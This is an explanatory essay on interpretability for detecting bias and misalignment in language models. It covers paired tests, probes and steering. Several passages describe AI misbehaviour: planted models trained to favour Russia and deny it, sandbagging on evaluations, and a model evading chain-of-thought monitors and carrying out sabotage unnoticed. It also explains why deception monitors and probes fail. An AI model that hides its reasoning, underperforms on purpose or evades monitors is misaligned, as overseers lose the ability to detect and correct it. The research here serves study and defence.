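# Using interpretability both to detect bias and to understand misaligned behaviour in AI models

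## Bias, misalignment and the tools that study both

Interpretability research explains what a machine learning model does in terms a person can understand, usually by examining the computation inside it. Researchers need it for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because nobody writes these models' rules by hand. Training instead adjusts billions of unlabelled numbers until the model continues text well. Researchers in two fields now use interpretability on these models for different purposes. Fairness researchers, whose work is usually called AI ethics, look for effects of race, gender and similar attributes on a model's decisions. AI safety researchers look for the causes of deception, flattery and unintended goals.

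### Two cases

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models for hiring bias. They gave the models résumés that differed only in a name or some other sign of race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men, even though every prompt warned against bias. When the models gave reasons, they never mentioned race or gender.

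These outputs show a shift in the situations the researchers tried, but they don't show what causes it. A model might infer the candidate's race from the name and use that inference in its answer, or it might react to something else the name suggests, such as social class. Both would produce similar interview rates in these tests, but the rates could differ if an employer rewrote the job advertisement. If researchers find a representation of race inside the model, and changing it shrinks the gap in interview rates, they have evidence about the cause and some reason to expect the same cause to operate in prompts nobody has tried.

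The safety example is artificial. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, then trained it further not to admit this when questioned. Safety researchers call such a fault a planted behaviour. They know what an audit of the model should find because they put it there, but the auditor does not. Most of the model's answers look ordinary, a slanted paragraph about gas pipelines reads like one opinion among many, and the model rarely admits its preference when asked directly. If an internal signal tied to Russia were active while the model wrote about a different subject, the auditor could use it to decide what to investigate. The hiring researchers did not need this help because they knew from the start that race and gender were the attributes to test.

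### The terms

Bias is a systematic shift in a model's decisions caused by some attribute of the input, whether or not the shift is unfair. For example, a model is biased if it recommends licensed nurses more often than unlicensed ones for a hospital post. Unfairness is bias that violates a stated moral or legal standard. An interview rate that depends on race, for instance, violates employment law in many countries. An interpretability tool can at best reveal the shift and its cause, so judging whether the shift is unfair requires a standard from outside the model. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend, for example by agreeing with a user who has made an obvious mistake.

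Bias and misalignment overlap. A hiring model that favours one race after being told not to is both biased and misaligned. One of the 56 models in AuditBench gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. This is strictly a bias, because the model's judgement changes with an attribute of the user. In practice, investigations of bias and misalignment differ more in what the investigator knows at the start than in the fault itself. A fairness researcher can usually name the attribute and construct counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in that attribute, such as one résumé under two names, while a safety researcher often has no attribute to vary.

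A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. For the word "she" in a résumé, for instance, the model computes several thousand numbers at every layer.

A direction is a vector in the space of possible activations along which a concept varies. The standard way to find one is to subtract averages. To get a gender direction, a researcher collects the activations h for many texts about women and many about men and computes

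d = mean(h, women) − mean(h, men).

If the method has worked, the further an activation lies along d, the more strongly the model represents the text as being about a woman. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level concepts such as factuality or gender as straight lines in this space.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. The most common kind computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, and classifies the property as present when the sum is positive. A probe trained on true and false statements, for example, might flag a new statement that the model represents as false. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, Naseem (2026) repeats the standard warning that an accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A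 model may encode every applicant's gender without using it to choose whom to interview.

Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. It is a network that converts an activation of N numbers into a longer list of M features, nearly all of them zero, from which it must reconstruct the original N numbers. The hope is that each feature has one meaning. The list is longer because models seem to pack more concepts into an activation than it has entries, so a single neuron (one entry in the activation) often responds to several unrelated things. In an AuditBench model with a planted hostility to AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder found features related to AI governance without labelled examples of that subject. This is useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, but matters less to one who already wants to test for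 racial bias.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. In the simplest version, the researcher picks a direction d and a strength α and replaces the activation h with h + αd at some layer. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, added a direction they had derived from pairs of honest and dishonest responses, to see whether the model would reveal its planted behaviour.

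Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, such as a paragraph weighing a candidate's experience before the verdict "Yes". It is part of the model's output, so reading it is a black-box method, meaning one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Chain of thought can omit a lot, as it did with the hiring models. Researchers call a bias unverbalized when it changes decisions but the chain of thought rarely mentions it. Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering are white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals and so require access to the model itself.

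### Explaining a decision and describing a mechanism

Explaining to a rejected applicant why a model turned down their application requires different methods from showing the company that deploys the model how it treats applicants in general, including those who have not applied yet.

Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations help explain a single decision. Saliency maps mark the parts of an input that most affected the output, such as the name of a university. Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have reversed the result, such as two more years of experience. To explain how a model makes decisions in general, researchers try to describe a mechanism. One method is activation patching, in which they run the model on one input, insert an activation recorded from a different input, and check whether the answer changes. Components that matter in such tests may form a circuit,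 a small part of the network that performs a specific function. The attempt to find circuits is called circuit analysis.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a finding about a neuron can be mistaken for evidence of bias. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor". Spanish requires a gender, the English gives none, and the masculine is the default, so the translation is correct and reveals nothing about bias. If a researcher then finds a neuron that drives the choice of "el", its role may still be unclear. When every doctor in the training data is a man and every man a doctor, the neuron's activity is equally consistent with responding to doctors, which would mean the model assigns gender by profession, and with responding to men, which would be ordinary grammar. Testing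 the model on sentences unlike the training data, about a male nurse or a female doctor, could show which explanation is right. Until someone does this, the claim that the model chose "el" because of the profession is a guess, and the only way to measure the bias is to count genders over many translations.

Their essay argues for what interpretability could contribute if its claims were reproducible and falsifiable, and they concede that many current claims are neither. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and a change that works on one input may fail on a similar one.

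A rejected application is a single event that somebody can ask about, but the loyal model's slight tilt is spread across hundreds of policy answers. An auditor who explained any one of those answers perfectly might learn only that it depended on the question. Safety researchers therefore have a stronger reason to study mechanisms, which may be part of why the two fields have ended up with partly different tools.

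### Two research communities

Researchers who study bias, usually within AI ethics, and those who study misalignment, usually within AI safety, mostly work separately and are not always on friendly terms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a complaint from each side. Critics of safety research hold that its concern with improbable catastrophes takes money and attention from harms that people already suffer. Critics of ethics research hold that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to translate into changes to a model. The study also examined co-authorship among 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Individual researchers were less divided, since 51% of those with at least two papers had some work in both fields,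 according to the study's keyword scores.

Their subjects differ too. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026, with Serena Oduro), written from a declared critical standpoint, used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract. The share of papers labelled safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The sorting rule partly explains this low count. Each paper got one label, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would have counted as ethics whoever wrote it and whatever tools it used.

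Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, asked how far authors in AI ethics and AI safety take up each other's concerns. They studied 3,555 papers, of which 1,775 come from the two main AI ethics conferences, going back to 2018. The other 1,780 are safety papers. Because safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an earlier collection with papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers, up to July 2025.

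GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score reflects how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. The integration score reflects how far it brings the concerns of both into one framework. Counting 3 and 4 as high and 1 and 2 as low on each score divides the 3,536 papers with an available full text into four groups.

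| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |

Of the 59 bridging papers, which join the two fields, 38 come from the safety side. The 95.4% figure measures how rarely authors engage with the other field, but the two fields may still share methods and topics. The scoring instructions did not count using these as engagement, so a fairness paper built entirely on a sparse autoencoder would score 1 if it never discussed safety as a field.

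Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that ethics and safety researchers both use saliency maps and counterfactual explanations to justify decisions as fair or as safe. Both also use autoencoders in the broad sense, ethics researchers to study bias in a model's representations and safety researchers to discover interpretable concepts. These shared methods largely explain individual decisions, whereas circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders, which aim to uncover a mechanism, appear almost only in safety research. The bridging papers do little to spread these mechanistic methods. Between 3.39% and 9.72% of papers in the three small groups deal with transparency, explainability and interpretability as a remedy, against 18.62% of disengaged papers. The lowest share must represent just two of the 59 bridging papers. With such small numbers, the differences are not significant after the study's correction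 for multiple comparisons, so they are at most a hint.

The scores deserve some caution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand: the 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three small groups, and 100 drawn at random from the rest. Their agreement with the model was modest, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's stated reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and revised their own scores when persuaded. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the revised scores were no longer independent of the model's. The 100 random papers also represent a pool of more than 3,300. If the model had wrongly left one in twenty of that pool out of the small groups, it would have missed about as many papers as the three groups contain. The broad finding of separation would survive such an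 error, but the count of 59 might not.

The evidence for the findings on methods is even weaker. One of the two authors assigned each paper up to three categories from its title and abstract, and nobody compared the assignments with a second person's. The choice of venues matters even more, because the ethics half of the corpus leaves out general machine learning and language-processing conferences, where much technical fairness research appears.

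Surveys organised by method find more overlap between research on bias and research on safety. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes an established procedure for gender bias, in which researchers use causal tests to find the parts of a model that carry the bias and then steer or edit those parts. In *Interpretation Meets Safety*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) list studies that apply probes and activation patching both to bias and to false statements by models. They also trace activation patching, now associated with safety research, to causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique that Vig and colleagues used in 2020 to study gender bias in language models. Conversely, Karvonen and Marks applied directions, by then common in safety research, to bias in hiring.

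Roytburg and Miller want researchers to make much more use of interpretability techniques developed for safety in the audits that ethics researchers have long demanded. Their proposal depends on a method that works for one purpose also working for the other. The two opening cases give some reason to doubt this. The hiring researchers had a named attribute and matched résumés to test it with, whereas an auditor of the loyal model has neither and must examine a model trained to withhold the answer.

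## Showing that the fault exists before looking inside

Both kinds of investigation start from the model's behaviour. A probe that can read each applicant's religion from a lending model's activations does not by itself show a fault, because the model may never use that information. The researcher first needs evidence of a difference in behaviour, such as a higher approval rate when applications mention a minority religion, for the internal finding to explain. The researcher also needs this measurement as a baseline to show later that a repair has closed the gap.

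### Fairness standards and how they conflict

Fairness researchers have several standards for judging a model's decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Equal treatment of counterfactual pairs requires the decision to stay the same when only the protected attribute changes. Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, require the model to approve the same share of each group. Equal error rates require the model to refuse the same share of the people in each group who would have repaid, and to approve the same share of those who would not. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) lists a weaker version called equal opportunity, which applies only to the people who would have repaid.

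These standards conflict when the groups repay at different rates. In the invented example below, 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay it.

| Lender's rule | Approved (A / B) | Would repay, refused (A / B) | Would default, approved (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 60 / 30 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Equal selection rates | 45 / 45 | 15 / 0 | 0 / 15 |
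| Equal error rates, imperfect model | 52 / 31 | 12 / 6 | 4 / 7 |

With perfect foresight the lender makes no mistakes, so its error rates are equal, but it approves twice as many people from group A as from group B. If it approves 45 from each group instead, it must refuse 15 people in group A who would have repaid and accept 15 in group B who will default. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that under any rule with equal selection rates, the error rate in at least one group is at least half the difference between the groups' repayment rates. Half the difference here is 15%.

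A line of algebra shows why equal selection rates and equal error rates rarely go together. Let b be the share of a group that would repay, t the share of those people whom the model approves, and f the share of the others whom it approves. Then

selection rate = b·t + (1 − b)·f = f + b(t − f).

If two groups have the same t and f but different b, their selection rates match only when t = f. The model then approves bad risks at the same rate as good ones, so its decisions contain no information about repayment. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a similar result for features, the quantities a classifier uses to make decisions. When repayment rates differ, removing group information from the features, both overall and within each outcome class, also removes everything in them that predicts the outcome.

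The table's last row shows another conflict, between equal error rates and calibration, which requires that people with the same score be equally likely to repay, whatever their group. In both groups, the model refuses 20% of the people who would repay and approves 10% of those who would not. Yet 92% of the approved applicants in group A repay (48 of 52), against 77% in group B (24 of 31), which violates calibration. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica objected to the unequal error rates of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores satisfied calibration, which it thought the more appropriate criterion, as *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) recounts. Proofs published in 2017 showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, no system can have both equal error rates and calibration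 unless it predicts perfectly.

Counterfactual pairs can give a different result from all of these standards. A lender that looked only at income would pass every paired test for religion and still approve different shares of two religious groups whose incomes differ. Which standard should take priority is likely to vary by application, according to *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020).

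Researchers who look for bias in language models mostly use pairs of inputs that differ only in the attribute being tested. To compare error rates, they would need to know who would have repaid a loan or done the job well, and old résumés don't record that. Selection rates mix the effect of the attribute with the effects of every other difference between the groups. A pair isolates the attribute's effect, and researchers hope to find the cause of that effect inside the model.

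### What counts as a fault in a misaligned model

Misalignment has no comparable list of criteria. The standard is what developers or users intended, which they often never wrote down. When the intent is written down, violations are easy to count. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports how well it stays within its "authorized scope", the limits on what it may do during a task. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike the loan example, this test compares two models on similar work and doesn't vary any attribute of the input.

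Researchers can also build tasks in which the result reveals misbehaviour. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives the example of an impossible coding task. No legitimate program can pass its tests, so a model that passes must have cheated.

Other faults leave no such trace. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous capabilities (sandbagging) gives the same wrong answers as a model that doesn't know the right ones. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that the answers themselves are harmless and only the reason for them is worrying. A counterfactual pair can expose the reason. The researcher gives the test twice, once with a sentence saying that developers will not deploy a model that scores too well, and checks whether the score drops. This is the same experiment as adding a religion to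 a loan application, except that the researcher had to guess what the model would react to. To catch the model from the first section that favours Russia, somebody would have to think of swapping one country for another in policy questions. This difficulty is one reason safety researchers practise on planted behaviours.

### A paired test

Suppose each of 2,500 loan applications is written in two versions, with and without a sentence giving the applicant's religion (these numbers are also invented). Adding the sentence turns 220 rejections into approvals and 130 approvals into rejections, and leaves the other 2,150 decisions unchanged. The effect on the approval rate is (220 − 130) / 2,500, or 3.6 percentage points.

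McNemar's test asks whether chance could produce such an imbalance. If religion had no effect, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and about 175 of the 350 flips would be approvals. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 90² / 350 ≈ 23.1.

By chance, a value above 3.84 would arise less than 5% of the time, and a value of 23.1 or higher less than twice in a million. The 2,150 unchanged decisions don't enter the formula because they favour neither direction.

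The test detects only a net shift. If the flips had split 175 to 175, the statistic would be zero, although 350 applicants would have received a different decision. Chance might explain all of those flips, since language models usually pick their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. Religion might also help some applicants and hurt others. Submitting each application twice without changes would show how many flips to expect from randomness alone.

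Testing many attributes also produces false alarms. A researcher who tries 100 irrelevant attributes at the 5% level should expect about five. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) began its study of loan decisions with 152 candidate attributes. Testing all of them would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05 / 152, about 0.0003, and the statistic would have to exceed 12.9 instead of 3.84. With 350 flips, a split of 194 to 156 would be enough for a single test, but 152 tests would require 209 to 141. The invented result still passes easily, but a real bias of two points might not, so a wide search for unknown biases is less likely to detect small ones.

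### An automated search for unstated biases

Arcuschin and colleagues wanted to find biases without naming them in advance, and to keep only those that the model's chain of thought conceals. Their procedure uses no internals. Other language models do most of the work:

1. A program sorts the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 texts and proposes concepts that might sway a decision, such as a formal tone, with an instruction for adding each concept to a text and another for removing it. It never sees the tested model's answers.
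2. GPT-4.1-mini follows the instructions and writes two versions of each input. GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per concept from 1 to 5 for whether only the concept changed. A concept survives if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5.
3. The tested model answers the original inputs. If it cites a concept as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the researchers drop the concept, since such a bias would not be hidden.
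4. The tested model decides on both versions of about 200 inputs, then on larger samples, with McNemar's test at each stage. A concept drops out if the model cites it in more than 30% of the flipped decisions, or if it has almost no chance of reaching significance.
5. A concept with very strong evidence can pass early, and the others must clear the corrected threshold by the time the inputs run out. Stopping early in both directions saves about a third of the cost.

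Another model, GPT-5-mini, judges whether the reasoning cites a concept. Merely repeating the applicant's name doesn't count as a citation, but calling the name irrelevant does. On 100 samples, this judge agreed with the human consensus 84% of the time. When they disagreed, the judge had usually found a citation where the humans had found none, so the procedure probably misses some hidden biases.

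The researchers tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. When Claude Sonnet 4 decided on loans, its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants who mentioned a minority religion than for those who mentioned a majority one. It cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

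In another pair, Claude Sonnet 4 gave opposite written assessments of the same income depending on the applicant's race. The applicant was a janitor seeking a loan, with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model found the income suspicious for a janitor, mentioned possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. A reader who saw only the rejection would find nothing wrong with it, because the suspicion is reasonable.

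Across the three tasks, every gender bias that passed the filters favoured women, and every racial or ethnic one favoured the group associated with a minority. These biases run in the same direction as those Karvonen and Marks found in hiring, but they are smaller, between 1.5 and 6 points. The search also found biases that earlier audits had not tested. Alibaba's QwQ-32B favoured résumés that mentioned fluent Spanish for a job that didn't require it. Three models approved more loans when the application was in flawless English, and two of those also preferred a formal tone. A lender might defend some of these preferences, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgement to whoever uses the procedure.

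A model with few hidden biases can still be unfair. In hiring, proficiency in English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, far more than any bias in the main results, but the filter removed it because the model cited it openly in 79% of its responses. Grok 4.1 Fast had no hidden biases in university admissions, largely because it wrote about race openly. For example, it said that an applicant's name suggested a minority background that "adds diversity value". An auditor checking for unequal treatment also has to look at the concepts that the filter discards.

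The generated pairs limit the method more seriously. GPT-5.2's check removed 235 of 556 concepts (42%), including nearly two thirds of those for hiring. Often it was impossible to change one concept without changing another. To make a candidate seem older, the generator added jobs from twenty years ago, which also gave the candidate more experience. To make a résumé longer, it added accomplishments. The check therefore removed that version of the age concept, although employers may be legally liable for age discrimination. Pairs that pass can still mislead, since a changed first name may suggest a different social class as well as a different race. There is also only weak evidence that the check is accurate. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand and came within one point of GPT-5.2 in 80% of cases, but a one-point difference can change the result, since a 3 fails and a 4 passes.

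To test the whole procedure, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and hide it. The procedure found 34 of 40 such secret biases, and correctly filtered out all 40 that the model was told to state openly. It was less consistent with natural biases. Over five runs on loan decisions by Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender bias every time but a bias towards ethnic minorities only twice. It also cannot find a bias that o3 doesn't propose.

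### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

Safety researchers rely on chain of thought more heavily than fairness researchers do. At several AI companies, a monitor, usually another language model, reads what a model writes while it works and flags signs of cheating or sabotage. This seems to work better than reading chain of thought for signs of bias. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that monitors reliably caught frontier models cheating on coding tasks, whereas the hiring models never mentioned race or gender.

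In the same year, Emmons and colleagues proposed an explanation. If a model can answer without writing anything, its chain of thought may be a justification for a decision it has already made. If the task is too hard for that, the model has to work through it in writing, and the monitor can read the steps. On this view, a name can affect a hiring decision without appearing in the chain of thought because the model can take it into account without writing anything, while rigging a coding test takes planning that the model has to write out.

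In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested seven reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. They recorded each model's default choice, then added an irrelevant detail that pushed towards another choice and counted how often the model switched. One version of each prompt included the detail as a casual remark or an unmentioned pattern, and the other told the model to act on the detail and hide having done so. The table gives the share of changed decisions (or, for ratings, of significant shifts) in which a monitor based on GPT-5 detected the influence. The guidance in the last column is an ordinary instruction to focus on relevant factors.

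| Task | Casual detail | Instruction to act and conceal | Casual detail with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 16% | 62% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, CVs, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% | 25% |
| Hard exam questions with a pattern in the example answers | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | 60% | not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 93% | 94% | 57% |

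Models instructed to hide an influence often revealed it by discussing the instructions. Most tests of monitoring in safety research tell the model to misbehave or give it an explicit incentive to, so they may overstate how well monitoring works on models that misbehave without either. The monitor was also given the exact detail to look for, which an auditor searching for an unknown fault would not have.

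When models were told to focus on practical factors such as price and timing, they switched their everyday choices almost as often as before, but the monitor's detection rate fell to 5%. In the hiring ratings, guidance lowered the rate from 46% to 9%. Part of the drop comes from reasoning that mentions the detail and then dismisses it. Arcuschin and colleagues would count that as a citation, so the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that the warnings against bias in every prompt of the hiring study may have stopped models from mentioning race while leaving much of its effect.

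Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar gap between artificial and natural influences. Chua and Evans had earlier found that when models followed a planted hint, reasoning models said so 59% of the time, against 7% for ordinary models. In the loan-decision task used by Arcuschin and colleagues, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and an ordinary model built from the same base each had three hidden biases, and they mentioned almost exactly the same share of the concepts that affected them. One pair of models on one task is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that training a model to reason makes it more likely to disclose its biases.

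### When the task requires the reasoning

To test the proposal, Duzan and Stickland made some of their details harder to use. Instead of stating that an airline's parent company had withheld wages, they scattered facts through the prompt that linked the airline to a contractor and the contractor to the offence. Most models needed written reasoning to connect a chain of six links, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 the chain had to be fifteen links long before they needed it. For everyday choices, the share of changed decisions that the monitor caught rose from 12% to 51%, as the proposal predicted, but it still missed about half. Because more capable models needed longer chains, the protection may shrink as models learn to do more without writing it down.

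Unlike the proposal, Bürger and colleagues distinguish between a task that requires written reasoning and one that requires writing about the particular attribute a monitor is looking for. A task may require the first without the second. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the records of patients with thyroid disorders and asked it to choose among ten diagnoses. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first, so the chain of thought could not be a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

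They then deleted one attribute at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least a thousand answers. If the model is right at a rate p₁ with the attribute and p₀ without it, then at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of its correct answers depended on the attribute. If it were right 50% of the time when it knew the patient's sex and 40% when it didn't, R would be 20%. The measured average for sex was 19%, and for an item in the record labelled "query on thyroxine" it was 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason. Sex is relevant to thyroid disease and made the diagnoses more accurate here, so this is bias without obvious unfairness, but the same silence would hide sex in a decision where it had no place.

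Bürger and colleagues tested whether the patient's sex affected the model's answer only at the very end, after it had reasoned about the laboratory results in writing. They took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, kept it fixed, and inserted the sex at the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis. This reproduced only about 7% of the full effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine item. Most of the influence must therefore pass through the written reasoning, where sex changes what the model writes without being stated as a reason, much as the janitor's race changed how the model described his income.

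The proposal still holds in a narrower form. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a monitor can rely on the written reasoning when dealing with the attribute itself takes many consecutive steps. Cheating on a difficult coding task may meet this condition. Sex, race and a slight political preference usually won't, so in this respect the model that favours Russia is more like the hiring models than like a model that cheats on tests. The evidence comes from harmless tasks and from models with at most 31 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

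For those larger models, the best public evidence comes from their developers. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could underperform on evaluations unnoticed and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests that told the model to evade. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card as saying that monitorability also declined in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the card as describing lower monitorability "across most output token lengths".

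This makes the encouraging figure from the 54,000 coding tasks harder to interpret. If the monitor that raised those flags relied on chains of thought, some of the fall could come from misbehaviour that Astra no longer writes about. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning. The decline in monitorability may be reversible, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that made models' behaviour easier to predict on three safety benchmarks, both from their chains of thought and from probes on their activations.

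A paired test works whether or not the model reports its reasoning honestly, but its results apply only to groups of answers. Bürger and colleagues can say that at least 19% of the correct diagnoses depended on the patient's sex, but they can't identify which ones, because the model might have reached any one of them without that information. They suggest that interpretability could one day show whether a single response depended on the patient's sex, which would require first finding where the model represents it.

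## Finding where a model represents an attribute or a trait

The procedure for finding where a model represents something is the same for an attribute of the input, such as a patient's sex, and for a trait of the model, such as dishonesty:

1. Collect two sets of texts that differ in the property.
2. Run the model on them and record its activations at one layer, for example at the last token of each text.
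3. Subtract one set's mean from the other's to get a direction, or train a probe on the labelled activations.
4. Test the direction or probe on new texts.

Lee and colleagues list studies that used the subtraction to find directions for invented facts and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Researchers use the same subtraction to find persona vectors, which they use to trace a fault back to training.

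### A worked example for gender

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model produces these invented activations for six sentences:

- about women: (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), with mean (5, 2)
- about men: (1, 2), (2, 0) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 1)

The gender direction is

d = (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1).

To score an activation, the researcher multiplies each entry by the matching entry of d and adds the results. The point halfway between the two means, (3.5, 1.5), scores 3 × 3.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 12, which can serve as the threshold. The sentences about women score 13, 18 and 20, and those about men score 5, 6 and 10. A new sentence with the activation (4, 3) scores 15, so the researcher would classify it as about a woman.

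A probe computes the same kind of sum, but training chooses the weights that best separate the labelled examples. If the second entry also varied with sentence length, training would give it less weight. Subtracting the means doesn't account for such variation within a group.

Both methods pick up anything that differs between the two sets. If the sentences about women were mostly about nurses, d would partly be a nursing direction. For gender, a researcher can easily prevent this with counterfactual pairs, such as the same sentence with "she" and with "he". The labels are also certain, because the researcher chose the pronoun.

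### The same steps for honesty

A researcher cannot label a statement as a lie from its wording alone, because a false answer may be a mistake. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs to know what the model represents as true, which is close to what the probe was meant to find out. Most researchers avoid the problem by telling the model to lie and using that instruction as the label.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes for deception on four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once under a prompt that asked for honesty and once under a prompt that asked for deliberately false answers. When asked for false answers, the models often gave correct ones anyway, so between 29% and 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may contain no deception. The probes still separated these examples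 from the honest ones with almost perfect accuracy, the same as for real lies.

A two-dimensional example shows how this might happen. Suppose the first entry of a vector rises by 1 when the model states something it represents as false, and the second rises by 4 when the prompt contains an instruction to deceive. Honest answers then lie near (0, 0) and instructed lies near (1, 4), so d = (1, 4) and the halfway threshold is 8.5. The probe would misclassify a correct answer given despite the instruction, at (0, 4), as deceptive because it scores 16, and an uninstructed lie, at (1, 0), as honest because it scores only 1. It would do very well on more examples of the kind it was built from, but would miss uninstructed lies, which are the ones that worry safety researchers.

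Kumar's results also fit a more favourable explanation, in which a model told to lie forms something like an intention to deceive, even when it answers correctly. His data can't distinguish between the two explanations. According to Kumar, every benchmark for deception probes at the time, including his own, relied on instructions to deceive, so it remained unknown whether the results apply to a model that deceives for its own reasons.

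*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) includes models that learned to give false answers through rewards in training. An apparent difference between these models and models instructed to give false answers did not recur in matched pairs from other model families. This is mildly encouraging for researchers who use acted dishonesty as a substitute for learned dishonesty, although a model rewarded for false answers in an experiment is still very different from one that deceives its developers in order to get deployed.

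### How well deception probes work

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example above a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes they trained on contrasting instructions and tested on other kinds of deception.

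Kumar's probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new questions of the kind they were trained on, but did much worse on other kinds. He also trained and tested probes on role-play, in which the model deceives while playing a character, and on answers that contradict what the model appears to believe when questioned separately. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

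| Training data | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.15 is worse than guessing and means the probe usually gives honest answers higher deception scores than lies. It must have learned a feature that accompanies lies in one dataset and honest answers in the other.

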